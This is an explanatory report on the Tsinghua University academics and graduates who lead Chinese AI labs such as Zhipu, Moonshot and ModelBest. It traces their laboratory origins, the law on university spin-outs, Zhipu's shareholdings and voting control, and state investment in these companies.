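# Tsinghua University graduates and faculty at the head of China's AI labs

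## Who leads the labs and which Tsinghua groups they came from

Tsinghua University in Beijing is China's leading university for science and engineering. Since 2019, several of its computer scientists have started companies that build large AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Some of their former students have started similar companies.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is the oldest of these companies. It was founded in Beijing in 2019, develops the GLM models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, also in Beijing, was founded in 2023 and makes the Kimi chatbot. ModelBest, a Beijing company founded in 2022, specialises in models small enough to run on a phone or in a car. Shengshu, founded in 2023, makes the video generator Vidu. StepFun, a Shanghai company founded the same year, develops openly released models. Two rivals, included for comparison,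 are DeepSeek of Hangzhou, whose cheap and capable model caused American technology shares to fall in January 2025, and MiniMax of Shanghai, which listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu.

Press reports call many of these firms "Tsinghua-linked", a label that covers four kinds of tie to the university. Serving professors still teach and supervise students there. Graduates took a degree there, perhaps long ago. Former researchers and staff worked in a Tsinghua laboratory but may have studied elsewhere. Advisers are academics who counsel a company or sit on its board without managing it. One person can have several of these ties, as Tang Jie of Zhipu does.

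| Company | Leader | Present post | Kind of tie | Tsinghua group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Chief scientist | Serving professor, graduate | Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng | Chief executive | Graduate, former staff | KEG |
| Zhipu | Liu Debing | Chairman | Former staff | KEG |
| Zhipu | Li Juanzi | Non-executive director | Serving professor, adviser | KEG |
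| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Chief executive | Graduate | KEG |
| Moonshot | Zhang Yutao | Chief technology officer | Graduate | KEG |
| ModelBest | Liu Zhiyuan | Chief scientist | Serving professor, graduate | Tsinghua NLP laboratory |
| ModelBest | Li Dahai | Chairman and chief executive | None known | – |
| Shengshu | Zhu Jun | Founder and chief scientist | Serving professor, graduate | Zhu's machine-learning group |
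| StepFun | Yin Qi | Chairman | Graduate | Yao Class |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Chief executive | None known | – |
| Naive AI | Dai Jifeng | Founder | Serving professor, graduate | Electronic engineering department |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Founder, chairman and chief executive | Former researcher | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder and chief executive | None known | – |

### The Knowledge Engineering Group: Zhipu and Moonshot

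Tang Jie studied automation at Yanshan University for his first degree, according to 投资界's *49岁，中国教授首富诞生* (2026), a profile marking his arrival on the Hurun list of China's richest people. In 2002 he entered Tsinghua's computer science department for a doctorate under Wang Kehong, working on data mining (finding patterns in large collections of data) and the semantic web, an effort to label web pages so that machines could interpret them. He joined the staff of the department's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in 2006. Few people in China were then using computers to analyse social networks, and Tang had no obvious way to get a grant, so he put his dissertation prize of 20,000 yuan into the work.

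The group's main product was AMiner, a search engine for research that also maps who works on what. It has served more than 30 million users since 2006, according to Caixin Global. In a July 2026 letter to Zhipu's staff, which appears in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026), Tang traced the company to the years when the academic search system ran on a single desktop computer. The laboratory had a reputation for hard work. Kevin Zhong, who was briefly with the team as a master's student, told To Vima that researchers sometimes stayed until 3 a.m. to finish an experiment, and that the group knew "perfectly how to monetize their work".

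Sources differ on who founded Zhipu. Caixin Global names Tang, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, who met at KEG and started the company in June 2019. 财新's *智谱三杰* (2026) gives their present posts as chief scientist, chief executive and chairman, respectively. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026) names Zhang, Wang Shaolan "and others" as the founders. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* credits two Tsinghua professors, Tang and Li Juanzi. These accounts can all be partly right, since a laboratory that turns into a company has no single founding moment. Li is now a non-executive director, according to the board list in etnet's *Company Information*, so she oversees the management but is not part of it.

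Zhang Peng entered Tsinghua as an undergraduate in 1998, stayed for a master's degree and joined KEG in 2005, a year before Tang finished his own doctorate. Zhang completed his doctorate in 2018, one year before Zhipu was founded. 投资界 describes him as Tang's doctoral student, which is a little misleading because the two had been colleagues for over a decade by then. Zhang had also been deputy director of a Tsinghua research centre for science and technology data, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in February 2025.

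According to Caixin Global, Liu Debing earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and joined Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. On that evidence, he belongs among the former staff, and the outlets that call him a Tsinghua alumnus are wrong. The Caixin text is a machine-written English digest of a longer article, so it calls for some caution, but it is specific about the institution, rank and year.

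KEG's connection to Moonshot is Yang Zhilin, who joined Tang's laboratory in the first term of his second year as an undergraduate. Tang later wrote, in a letter recommending Yang for Tsinghua's highest undergraduate scholarship, that Yang was at the core of the team within weeks. 凤凰网科技's *11年前清华一场答辩刷屏* (2026) recounts the letter and Yang's presentation to the scholarship panel in November 2014. Yang's project aimed to stop rumours from spreading on social networks. He made the computation tens of times faster by splitting it across many processors. He also cut labelling costs by up to 95% with active learning, in which the software picks the examples most worth labelling by hand. Another algorithm handled posts as they arrived. Each piece of work led to a paper at an international conference, and Tencent and Huawei adopted the parallel method.

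Yang then left for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and he also worked at Google and Meta. He returned to China and helped with Tang's research while deciding to start his own company, To Vima reports. His co-founder and chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, has a Tsinghua doctorate and also came through KEG. *COSNET*, a 2015 paper on matching one person's accounts across different social networks, was co-written by Yang, Zhang and Tang, Zhipu's chief scientist, eight years before Moonshot existed. Zhipu took over KEG's people and results, whereas Yang learned to do research there and spent most of the following years elsewhere.

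### The NLP laboratory and Zhu Jun's group

ModelBest came from another part of the same department, the natural language processing (NLP) laboratory, which works on getting computers to handle human language. Sun Maosong, a senior figure in Chinese language computing, led the laboratory and supervised Liu Zhiyuan's doctorate, completed in 2011. Liu stayed on as a teacher, and he is now ModelBest's chief scientist while still on the faculty. 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) calls him a professor, but his Tsinghua University page lists him as an associate professor.

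Li Dahai, a former partner and chief technology officer at the question-and-answer site Zhihu, runs ModelBest day to day as chairman and chief executive. The Wire China also lists Zeng Guoyang, a co-founder born in 1998, who was chief technology officer in early 2025. Zeng has a Tsinghua bachelor's degree and worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. ModelBest still does research with Tsinghua. In 2024 the company and a Tsinghua team proposed a "densing law", a claimed regularity in how much capability developers can fit into a model of a given size. The idea is close to ModelBest's own strategy, since its business is small models. The paper made the cover of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

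Shengshu grew out of research on image generation. Zhu Jun took his bachelor's degree and doctorate at Tsinghua, did postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon and returned to lead a group on statistical machine learning. In September 2022 the group published U-ViT, a design for diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Most diffusion models at the time used convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. U-ViT used a transformer instead, the architecture behind language models. Zhu founded Shengshu in 2023, and Bao Fan, the paper's first author and Zhu's doctoral student, became its chief technology officer. Shengshu and Tsinghua jointly presented Vidu in April 2024. Zhu is not among The Wire China's 52 names, so that list is an incomplete measure of the network.

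### The Yao Class

Andrew Yao, a former Princeton professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, set up an undergraduate programme at Tsinghua in 2005 to train an elite in the subject. Students in the programme, known as the Yao Class, share teachers and classmates but, unlike members of a laboratory, have no common research project or code that a company could take over.

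StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, is a Yao Class graduate. He founded Megvii, a facial recognition company, with two classmates and later took a master's degree at Columbia University. WireScreen, a firm that traces the ownership of Chinese companies, dates his chairmanship to January 2026 in *Built and Owned* (2026), nearly three years after Jiang Daxin and others started StepFun. To Vima reports, without giving names, that two former Tsinghua researchers, one of them from the Yao Class, founded model companies in Shanghai. If the Yao Class founder is meant to be Yin, the report overstates Tsinghua's role in creating StepFun.

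At Tencent, the internet company that owns WeChat, the most prominent Tsinghua graduate is Yao Shunyu (no relation to Andrew Yao). He took his doctorate at Princeton and worked at OpenAI before Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. To Vima reports that Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates from OpenAI. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) maps career paths across Chinese AI laboratories. Tsinghua's Yao Class programme appears in them repeatedly, and the destinations include StepFun, Tencent and the American company Meta. Yao Class graduates are evidently likely to get senior research jobs, though it is harder to predict at which company.

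### How people and methods travel

Supervision is the oldest connection, and Tang's supervision of Yang is the clearest example. Future competitors also wrote papers together in the large collaborations of 2020 and 2021, most of which were organized through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute where Tang was a vice director.

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, BAAI gathered academics to build a Chinese equivalent. Zhipu took part in the project, called Wu Dao. Wu Dao 2.0, from June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That was ten times GPT-3's 175 billion, but the comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage because it used a "mixture of experts" design, which routes each input to a few specialised parts of the network, leaving most parameters unused.

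Three papers from this work show who was there:

- *CPM* (2020) described a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters, a forerunner of Wu Dao's text models. Its 25 authors include Liu Zhiyuan and Zeng Guoyang, who would found ModelBest two years later, as well as Sun Maosong, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi.
- *GLM* (2021) introduced the training method that gave Zhipu's models their name: the model learns by filling in spans deleted from a text. Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie are its last two authors.
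- *FastMoE* (2021) presented the software that made mixture-of-experts training practical at Wu Dao's scale. Yang and Tang are again among the authors.

The future founders of Moonshot and ModelBest worked on Wu Dao alongside Zhipu's chief scientist. According to Caixin Global, Zhipu found the giant model slow and expensive to train, so it turned to smaller GLM models. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters, buying used graphics chips from game developers to save money, and it unveiled GLM-130B in August 2022. By early 2025 Zhipu owned 4% of ModelBest, according to The Wire China.

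Since then the labs have probably learned more from each other through open publication than through personal acquaintance. To Vima best documents the exchange between Moonshot and DeepSeek, which has no Tsinghua founder. Moonshot's K2 and K3 models use mixture of experts, which DeepSeek had shown to be workable. They also use variants of DeepSeek's multihead latent attention, which saves memory by keeping a compressed record of the earlier conversation. DeepSeek in turn adopted a training technique that Moonshot had refined. Both companies publish their methods and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so they didn't need a shared professor to learn from each other. Liang Wenfeng talked to Tang in 2023, the year Liang started DeepSeek, and Tang told his staff that he was impressed by Liang's "different ways of thinking". Nothing suggests that DeepSeek's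 methods came from that conversation.

Dai Jifeng founded Naive AI, a Beijing AI developer, in February 2026. The Information's *A Tsinghua Professor’s Stealth LLM Startup Hits $1.4 Billion Valuation* reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that the company had raised $400 million in three rounds at a valuation above $1.4 billion. Dai teaches in Tsinghua's electronic engineering department, so he comes from outside KEG and the NLP laboratory. *MiniMax*, an entry in LLMpeople's online directory of model researchers, cites his homepage in listing a Tsinghua doctorate and jobs at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's Beijing laboratory; SenseTime, an older Chinese computer vision company; and StepFun. Calling Dai a Tsinghua founder is accurate but leaves out most of his career.

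### How dominant is the network?

Of the 52 people on The Wire China's roster, WireScreen counted 16 who had worked at Microsoft at any point in their careers and five who currently work at Tsinghua. The Tsinghua figure leaves out people who used to work there, so the comparison can understate the university's presence.

The count also defines present employment narrowly. The roster gives Tsinghua as the main institution for exactly five people: Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the veteran AI researcher Zhang Bo, the former Baidu president Zhang Yaqin, and Zhou Bowen, who also heads the Shanghai AI Lab. If these are the five WireScreen counted, as seems likely, its count omits Tang Jie, whom the roster lists under Zhipu. Tang is the central figure in the whole network, so a count without him needs redoing, and the roster's short biographies make that possible.

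| What one counts among the 52 | People |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua as headline institution | 5 |
| Any current Tsinghua post, including adjunct | 7 |
| Tsinghua study or degree in the biography | 6 |
| Any Tsinghua tie in the biography | 11 |
| The same, plus ties known from elsewhere | at least 14 |
| Ever worked at Microsoft | 16 |

Including Yang Zhilin, Yin Qi and Yan Junjie raises the count from 11 to 14. The roster gives only the later American degrees for Yang and Yin, so any count based on it misses their obvious Tsinghua backgrounds. Yan's connection is weaker. MiniMax's *Management Team* lists a mathematics degree from Southeast University, a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and then postdoctoral research at Tsinghua, so he is a former researcher there, not a graduate. The total is a minimum because the biographies usually mention only a person's highest degree, and more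 undergraduate ties are surely missing.

Tsinghua and Microsoft are close when compared on the same basis, and some people have ties to both. Zhang Yaqin and Harry Shum, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua, were both senior Microsoft executives, and Yin Qi did research at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory before graduate school.

WireScreen classes ten of the 52 as people who build models at start-ups. Seven of them have some Tsinghua tie: Tang, Zhang Peng, Yang, Zhang Yutao, Zeng, Yan and Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan, who has a Tsinghua master's degree. Only two, Jiang Daxin of StepFun and Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, have Microsoft in their biographies. Former Microsoft employees are more common at the big technology platforms, in academia and among investors. Ten people is a tiny sample, and two of them come from Zhipu and two from Moonshot. Five of the eight companies have a Tsinghua tie,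 or four if Yan's postdoctoral stay is excluded.

Tsinghua's lead is largest in counts of researchers below the lab heads. Tech Buzz China found 27 Tsinghua connections among the people it tracks, more than the next three universities combined, with Microsoft Research Asia as the most common Western link. A connection may be a degree from long ago or a current job, and directories can be unreliable about current jobs. LLMpeople lists Dai Jifeng under both DeepSeek and MiniMax, but the homepage it cites for him lists StepFun. Counting degrees shows how many Chinese AI researchers Tsinghua trained, while the university's present reach into companies is measured by current posts, which are far fewer.

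Several important labs are exceptions to this pattern. Liang Wenfeng, who financed DeepSeek from his own hedge fund, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Jiang Daxin took his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in New York State and spent more than 16 years at Microsoft before he co-founded StepFun. Yan of MiniMax spent over six years at SenseTime. MiniMax's chief operating officer, Yun Yeyi, and the head of its visual models, Zhou Yucong, also worked there, and they hold degrees from Johns Hopkins and Beihang University. Zhao Pengyu, who leads MiniMax's language-model research, studied at Peking University.

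## How a Tsinghua laboratory becomes a company

Unlike a graduate starting an AI company, a professor who wants to sell a laboratory's work through a company usually has to get the rights from Tsinghua. Under China's patent law, an invention belongs to the employer if an employee made it as part of the job or mainly with the employer's resources. The university can take shares in the company in return for the rights.

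### The law and Tsinghua's rules

The main legal text is the Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements, which China's legislature passed in 1996 and amended in August 2015. The amended law lets universities decide for themselves whether to sell their research, license it or invest it in a company, and lets them keep the income. It also raised the inventors' minimum reward from 20% to 50%. If a university takes shares instead of cash, the inventors get at least half the shares, unless they have agreed to other terms.

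A spin-out of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. The inventors and the university agree which patents, software and know-how the company will receive.
2. They set a price by negotiation, by auction or through a technology exchange. If they negotiate, the university has to announce the proposed price internally, which gives colleagues a chance to object.
3. The company issues shares worth that price.
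4. The university and the inventors divide the shares. Tsinghua's rules give the inventors 70%, and the university and the inventors' department share the rest.
5. Huakong Technology Transfer, the company that manages Tsinghua's shares in spin-outs, takes the university's portion.

Under rules that China's cabinet issued in February 2016, a professor may work part-time at a company with the university's consent, as long as the university work gets done. A professor may instead leave to run the company, and the university will normally keep the post open for up to three years. The head of a university may take a cash reward but in principle no shares, a restriction that doesn't apply to the head of a laboratory.

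Tang Jie, Liu Zhiyuan and Zhu Jun kept their Tsinghua posts and became chief scientists of their companies. This fits the part-time route, in which the professor guides the research and someone else runs the business.

### Zhipu's founding shares

Zhipu was incorporated on 11 June 2019 with registered capital of 10 million yuan. The company counts six founders: Tang, Li Juanzi, Liu Debing, Zhang Peng, Xu Bin and Wang Shaolan. Press accounts of who founded it differ, each naming some of the six.

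| Shareholder at founding | Stake |
|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu Debing controls | 49.38% |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% |
| CAS Star, a venture investor | 10.67% |
| Li Juanzi | 4.00% |
| Liu Debing | 0.80% |
| Xu Bin | 0.80% |
| Zhang Peng | 0.40% |

Tang, Li, Liu, Xu and Zhang held 27.97% of the company in their own names, and Huakong Technology Transfer held 11.99%. Of the combined 39.96%, the five had 70% and Huakong 30%, which matches Tsinghua's formula too closely to be a coincidence. Most likely, the university and the inventors received about 40% of the new company in exchange for the laboratory's research and then split that stake according to the formula. If the company issued those shares at face value, the price of the research was about 4 million yuan.

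Wang held his interest indirectly, through a 4.21% stake in Beijing Lianpai. Zhang Bo, the veteran Tsinghua AI researcher, held 2.65% of Beijing Lianpai. Zhipu called Zhang Bo its chief scientist at the time of the listing, and Caixin gave Tang that title in a 2026 profile.

A later deal shows the valuation step more clearly. In 2021 a company called Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan agreed to put intellectual property into Zhipu. Zhiyuan is also the Chinese name of BAAI, the institute behind Wu Dao, so this was probably its investment arm. An appraisal valued the property at about 20.37 million yuan as of 31 March 2021. Zhipu's value before the deal was 387.02 million yuan, so the contributor's share was:

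20.37 ÷ (387.02 + 20.37) = 5.0%

In August 2025 Innovation Zhiyuan sold part of this holding, less than a third of the shares it had originally received, for 80 million yuan. That was nearly four times the appraised value of the whole contribution. An appraiser can hardly foresee such growth, which is a good reason for a research institution to ask for shares rather than cash.

### Tsinghua's stake since the listing

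Zhipu raised more than 8.3 billion yuan from investors before it listed. Each round added new shares, so existing holders owned a smaller percentage unless they bought more. Zhipu became a joint-stock company, the form it needed to list, on 26 March 2025. Five days later it signed an agreement with the investment bank CICC to prepare for the listing (Chang and Li, 2025, *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*).

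Huakong Technology Transfer held 3.53% of Zhipu, or about 15.5 million shares, after the January 2026 listing. Its 2019 holding alone would have shrunk to about 2.7% by then, so it must have acquired more shares, perhaps in return for later research. Two investment funds, Beijing Huakong and Qingdao Huakong, also own Zhipu shares. Zhang Yang, a private investor, controls both, so their holdings don't belong in Tsinghua's total.

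The stake has shrunk twice since the listing. In February the underwriters used their option to sell about 5.6 million extra shares. In July Zhipu arranged to sell up to 19.78 million more to professional investors, on terms set out in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a stock exchange filing under Zhipu's legal English name. With an unchanged 15.5 million shares, Tsinghua's percentage after a full placing is:

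15.54 million ÷ (445.84 million + 19.78 million) = 3.34%

| Stage | Shares in issue | Tsinghua's stake | Founders' voting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | 402.81 million | 3.86% | 33.03% |
| Listing, 8 January 2026 | 440.23 million | 3.53% | 30.22% |
| After the extra shares, February 2026 | 445.84 million | 3.48% | 29.84% |
| After the placing, July 2026 | 465.62 million | 3.34% | 28.57% |

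It is safe to assume that Tsinghua sold nothing, because Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling them for 12 months. Huakong Technology Transfer cannot sell until January 2027.

The value of Tsinghua's stake depends less on its percentage than on Zhipu's share price. The stake was worth about HK$1.8 billion at the listing price of HK$116.20, HK$3.9 billion when Zhipu's market value reached HK$110 billion, and about HK$24.7 billion at the July placing price of HK$1,588. The placing reduced the stake by about 0.15 percentage points and stood to raise HK$31.4 billion for Zhipu, more than six times what the listing had raised.

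More dilution is likely. In June 2026, shareholders approved a second listing on a mainland exchange. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) said that Zhipu had completed the compulsory preparation for it and denied press reports that the company had withdrawn.

### Who controls Zhipu

Eight shareholders, not Tsinghua, control Zhipu through an agreement they signed in April 2023 to vote together. Five are people: Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng. The other three are partnerships: Beijing Lianpai and two that hold shares for staff. Huakong Technology Transfer is not a party to the agreement.

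Hong Kong's listing rules treat anyone with 30% or more of the votes as a controlling shareholder. The group barely met that test at the listing, and the extra shares sold in February took it below 30%. Knowledge Atlas Technology now calls the group the "Single Largest Group of Shareholders". In practice little has changed, because no other investor comes close. Funds run by the venture firm Legend Capital, one of the largest outside holders, had 6.16% at the listing.

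Liu controls the votes on more than three-quarters of the group's shares, through his own small holding and as general partner of all three partnerships. Staff who own interests in the two share vehicles receive the financial benefit but no vote. Liu, a former university engineer who took his doctorate elsewhere, therefore has the largest block of votes at this Tsinghua spin-out. Tang, the best-known founder, had 6.10% of the company after the listing.

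Tang was not on the board in July 2026. Knowledge Atlas Technology lists nine directors:

- **Executive directors:** Liu Debing, Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan
- **Non-executive directors:** Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng
- **Independent directors:** Yang Qiang, Xie Deren and Xu Wenming

Li Jiaqing is Legend Capital's nominee. Li Juanzi is a founder and a member of the voting group, so her board seat is not evidence that Tsinghua has a representative there. Tang can influence the company through his research role and his shares, but he has no vote on the board.

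### ModelBest, Shengshu and Moonshot

Ownership is more dispersed at ModelBest. It has no controlling shareholder, and its largest holder owns 16.45%.

ModelBest is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The securities regulator published the company's first filing on 11 August 2026, and Caixin's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026) put its latest valuation above 20 billion yuan. A person close to ModelBest told Caixin that the company hoped to list by the end of the year. It may be the first large-model developer to list through a route for companies without profits, which the exchange opened to the industry in June. To qualify, a company must have released at least one large model that is in use at scale. The prospectus should show whether Tsinghua owns shares and on what terms the company obtained the NLP laboratory's research.

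Shengshu, founded by a serving professor, looks much like Zhipu from the outside. Its ties to Tsinghua are consistent with the university having transferred research in exchange for shares, but they don't prove that it did. Tsinghua could also have licensed the work for a fee, or Shengshu could have written its own code based on published papers. U-ViT was published before the company existed.

Moonshot is a different case, because Yang Zhilin was a graduate with no Tsinghua post when he started it. WireScreen found 13 direct shareholders in its Beijing operating company. Yang has 51.8%, two investment partnerships have 11.8% and 4.0%, and Tencent holds a stake through an investment vehicle. Tsinghua is not among the holders that WireScreen names. The other nine are individuals and partnerships, a description that would not fit a university holding company like Huakong Technology Transfer.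 Tsinghua could have a small indirect interest through a fund. It could also have a stake in a parent company abroad, which Chinese filings would not show. But there is no sign that it received shares for Yang's years there as a student.

### Dealings among the companies and the university

Zhipu has invested in other companies with Tsinghua roots. In early 2025 it owned 4% of ModelBest, a stake that would be worth about 800 million yuan at ModelBest's latest valuation, although later funding rounds have probably diluted it. Zhipu also bought a stake in Shengshu. Both companies compete with Zhipu only in part. Zhipu stands to gain if they succeed, but its holdings are too small to give it much say in their decisions.

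In September 2023 Zhipu agreed to pay 73 million yuan in cash for the 95% of Beijing Lingxin Intelligent that it didn't already own. The sellers included Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, and a shareholder called Tsinghua Technology. The parties negotiated the price with reference to an independent valuation.

Zhipu's closest link is still with the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). Before its listing, Zhipu told investors that its core technical team works with KEG on research and that its university ties help it find promising scientists early. Li Juanzi leads KEG and sits on Zhipu's board, so she has duties to both.

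Outsiders may learn little about such dealings. Hong Kong's rules on "connected transactions" require companies to disclose many of their deals with insiders, including directors and holders of at least 10% of the votes. Huakong Technology Transfer held more than 10% of Zhipu in 2019 but far less by the time of the listing, and Zhipu classes it as an independent third party. A research contract between Zhipu and Tsinghua would therefore not automatically count as a deal with an insider, even though the university owns shares in Zhipu and the head of its partner laboratory is a director.

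Ownership of new work can also become unclear when a professor works for both Zhipu and Tsinghua. Zhipu's employment contracts give the company whatever its staff invent in their jobs, and patent law gives Tsinghua the same claim to its employees' inventions. Both could therefore claim the same idea, and only a detailed agreement between them can settle which one owns it.

### The case for and against

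The best argument for spin-outs is that a company can spend more on research. Tang once had to put his own prize money into his work, whereas Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, far more than a university group could expect. Zhipu also commercialized its research quickly. It began selling access to its models in 2021, two years after its founding, and had more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025. Its revenue rose from 57 million yuan in 2022 to 312 million in 2024.

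It is less clear how much of this required a formal transfer from the university. DeepSeek and Moonshot became leading developers without one, but Zhipu started four years earlier, when private investors had much less reason to back a large Chinese language model. The laboratory's research and staff were probably worth more to a new company in 2019 than in 2023.

So far, Tsinghua's only return is a rise in the value of its Zhipu shares. It can't sell them before January 2027, and Zhipu, which lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024, is unlikely to pay dividends soon. The potential gain is still enormous compared with the roughly 1.2 million yuan Tsinghua would have received if it had taken cash in 2019 at the shares' face value. But Zhipu is an exceptional success, so this gain is a poor guide to what Tsinghua earns from an ordinary spin-out.

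Conflicts of interest are the most serious objection. Li Juanzi's personal holding in Zhipu was worth about HK$5.3 billion at the July placing price. A laboratory head normally chooses research topics, advises students on their careers and decides when to publish, and all three can affect Zhipu. Tsinghua therefore needs somebody without shares in the company to review those decisions, although her holding isn't evidence that she has put Zhipu's interests ahead of KEG's.

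Double posts also worry people who study research security. The *OpenGates Brief* (2021) by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security threats through public records, describes academics who work for university companies with defence customers while keeping access to international research networks through their university posts. The brief concerns defence joint ventures, not Zhipu, but the double post works in the same way. Foreign colleagues may think they are collaborating only with a professor when they are also helping a company.

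The evidence on whether students shared in the gains from their work is mixed. According to Kevin Zhong, KEG's researchers worked very long hours. A company that recruits from its founders' laboratory also benefits from training that the university paid for. But some junior people did receive a share. One of Zhipu's two staff shareholding vehicles includes 16 full-time interns, who write code and help train models, and the other has 426 current and former employees. The company's interns are not the same group as the laboratory's students, however, and a doctoral student who improved GLM at Tsinghua but never joined Zhipu may have received nothing.

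The complaint that public research has become private wealth also has some merit. Zhipu calls GLM its proprietary framework and credits KEG with leading its development. Tang's shares were worth about HK$42.6 billion at the placing price, compared with HK$24.7 billion for the university that employed him and housed the work. That imbalance follows from a policy that lawmakers designed to give inventors a strong reason to commercialise their results. Zhipu has also given the public more than 50 open models, which developers had downloaded over 45 million times by June 2025.

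## What the network means for links to the state

Tsinghua is a public university under the Ministry of Education. China's Higher Education Law puts the president of every public university under the leadership of its Communist Party committee, which makes the Party secretary the most senior official on campus. The state also funds much of the research. To Vima reports that the government has spent heavily on universities such as Tsinghua. Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, has worked on more than 30 major research projects, with partners including the Ministry of Science and Technology.

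Tang Jie, Liu Zhiyuan and Zhu Jun kept their university posts when they started companies, so they still have a public employer, unlike Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. But the Party's authority over companies doesn't depend on ties to a university. The Company Law requires firms to let Party organisations operate inside them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. DeepSeek and MiniMax have the same duties under these laws as Zhipu. If Tsinghua brings a company closer to the state than its rivals, the difference should show in its investors, its customers, its founders' work as government advisers or its contact with officials.

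### State money in the companies

Chinese governments often invest in start-ups through funds, so their names may not appear on a company's share register. WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships on several registers back to their final owners, as of 6 August 2026. A stake found this way is called a look-through stake.

| Company | Share held by government bodies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
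| Moonshot | 18.1% | Beijing operating company, traced through funds |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, or 8.4% with Tsinghua's stake | Listed company, from its own disclosures |
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Hangzhou operating company |
| StepFun | Not yet known | New share register pending |

Eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1% of Moonshot. The largest holder is the national pension reserve with 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%. State enterprises and "guidance funds", which governments set up to steer private money into chosen industries, have further stakes that WireScreen counts separately.

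Comparing these figures for state ownership is misleading, because WireScreen traced Moonshot's investors but took Zhipu's percentage from its listing documents. Moonshot's figure is more than three times Zhipu's, although Zhipu is the one that came out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Zhipu also disclosed who owns its larger investors, so those investors can be traced in much the same way as Moonshot's. The table gives the stakes just after the January 2026 listing.

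| Investor in Zhipu | Government behind it | Stake | Part traced to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | Wuqing district, Tianjin | 3.57% | 2.37% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 1.88% | 1.87% |
| AI Fund | Beijing | 1.81% | 1.80% |
| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | National pension reserve | 1.52% | 1.49% |
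| Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | Hangzhou | 1.31% | 1.31% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu high-tech zone | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Junlian Jinfan and Qiming Rongkai | Xiamen and Kunshan | 1.33% | 0.56% |
| **Total** | | | **15.4%** |

This estimated total is about three times the 4.9% in WireScreen's comparison. It counts everything a government-controlled company owns as the government's, which overstates the state's share if the company has private shareholders, and it leaves out small investors whose owners Zhipu didn't describe. Without Beijing's AI Fund and the Daxing fund, the two that rely on guidance-fund money, the total is about 12.5%. On either total, Zhipu's state share is much closer to Moonshot's than the published figures suggest. Adding Tsinghua's own 3.5% would make the two companies' state shares roughly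 equal.

Even this comparison is imperfect because the figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek leave out any parent company abroad. The state's share of either group as a whole could be quite different.

A look-through stake also measures money rather than votes. Most investors in a fund supply cash and leave the voting to its manager. Pudong district, for example, put up 99.8% of the money in Zhihui Linghang, but a private firm manages the fund. Hunan province, by contrast, controls the manager of a fund that owns 1.87% of Zhipu, though the manager supplied only about 4% of the fund's money. In all, government-controlled companies manage or co-manage funds that hold about 11% of Zhipu. These companies belong to seven governments, and none has joined the agreement under which the founders vote together.

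Before the listing, Zhipu's outside investors approved the company's annual budget and had special rights to receive information and nominate directors, which gave them more power than their shareholdings alone would have. The special rights ended when the shares began trading, so the city funds now have much less formal influence.

DeepSeek, by contrast, has no Tsinghua founder. A national AI fund owns just 0.28% of the company, but under the reported terms of the June 2026 funding round, it is the only outside investor with a vote. Liang Wenfeng can easily outvote the fund because he has an 81.6% interest and kept the votes. Still, the arrangement suggests that the state wanted a formal place at a leading lab.

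State investors have also backed StepFun and ModelBest. Shanghai state funds, the state insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined StepFun's January 2026 funding round. ModelBest's investors include Beijing's AI fund, Zhongguancun Science City and the investment arm of China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, according to DoNews's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026). Beijing's AI fund and Zhongguancun Science City also own shares in Zhipu. The size of these stakes is not public.

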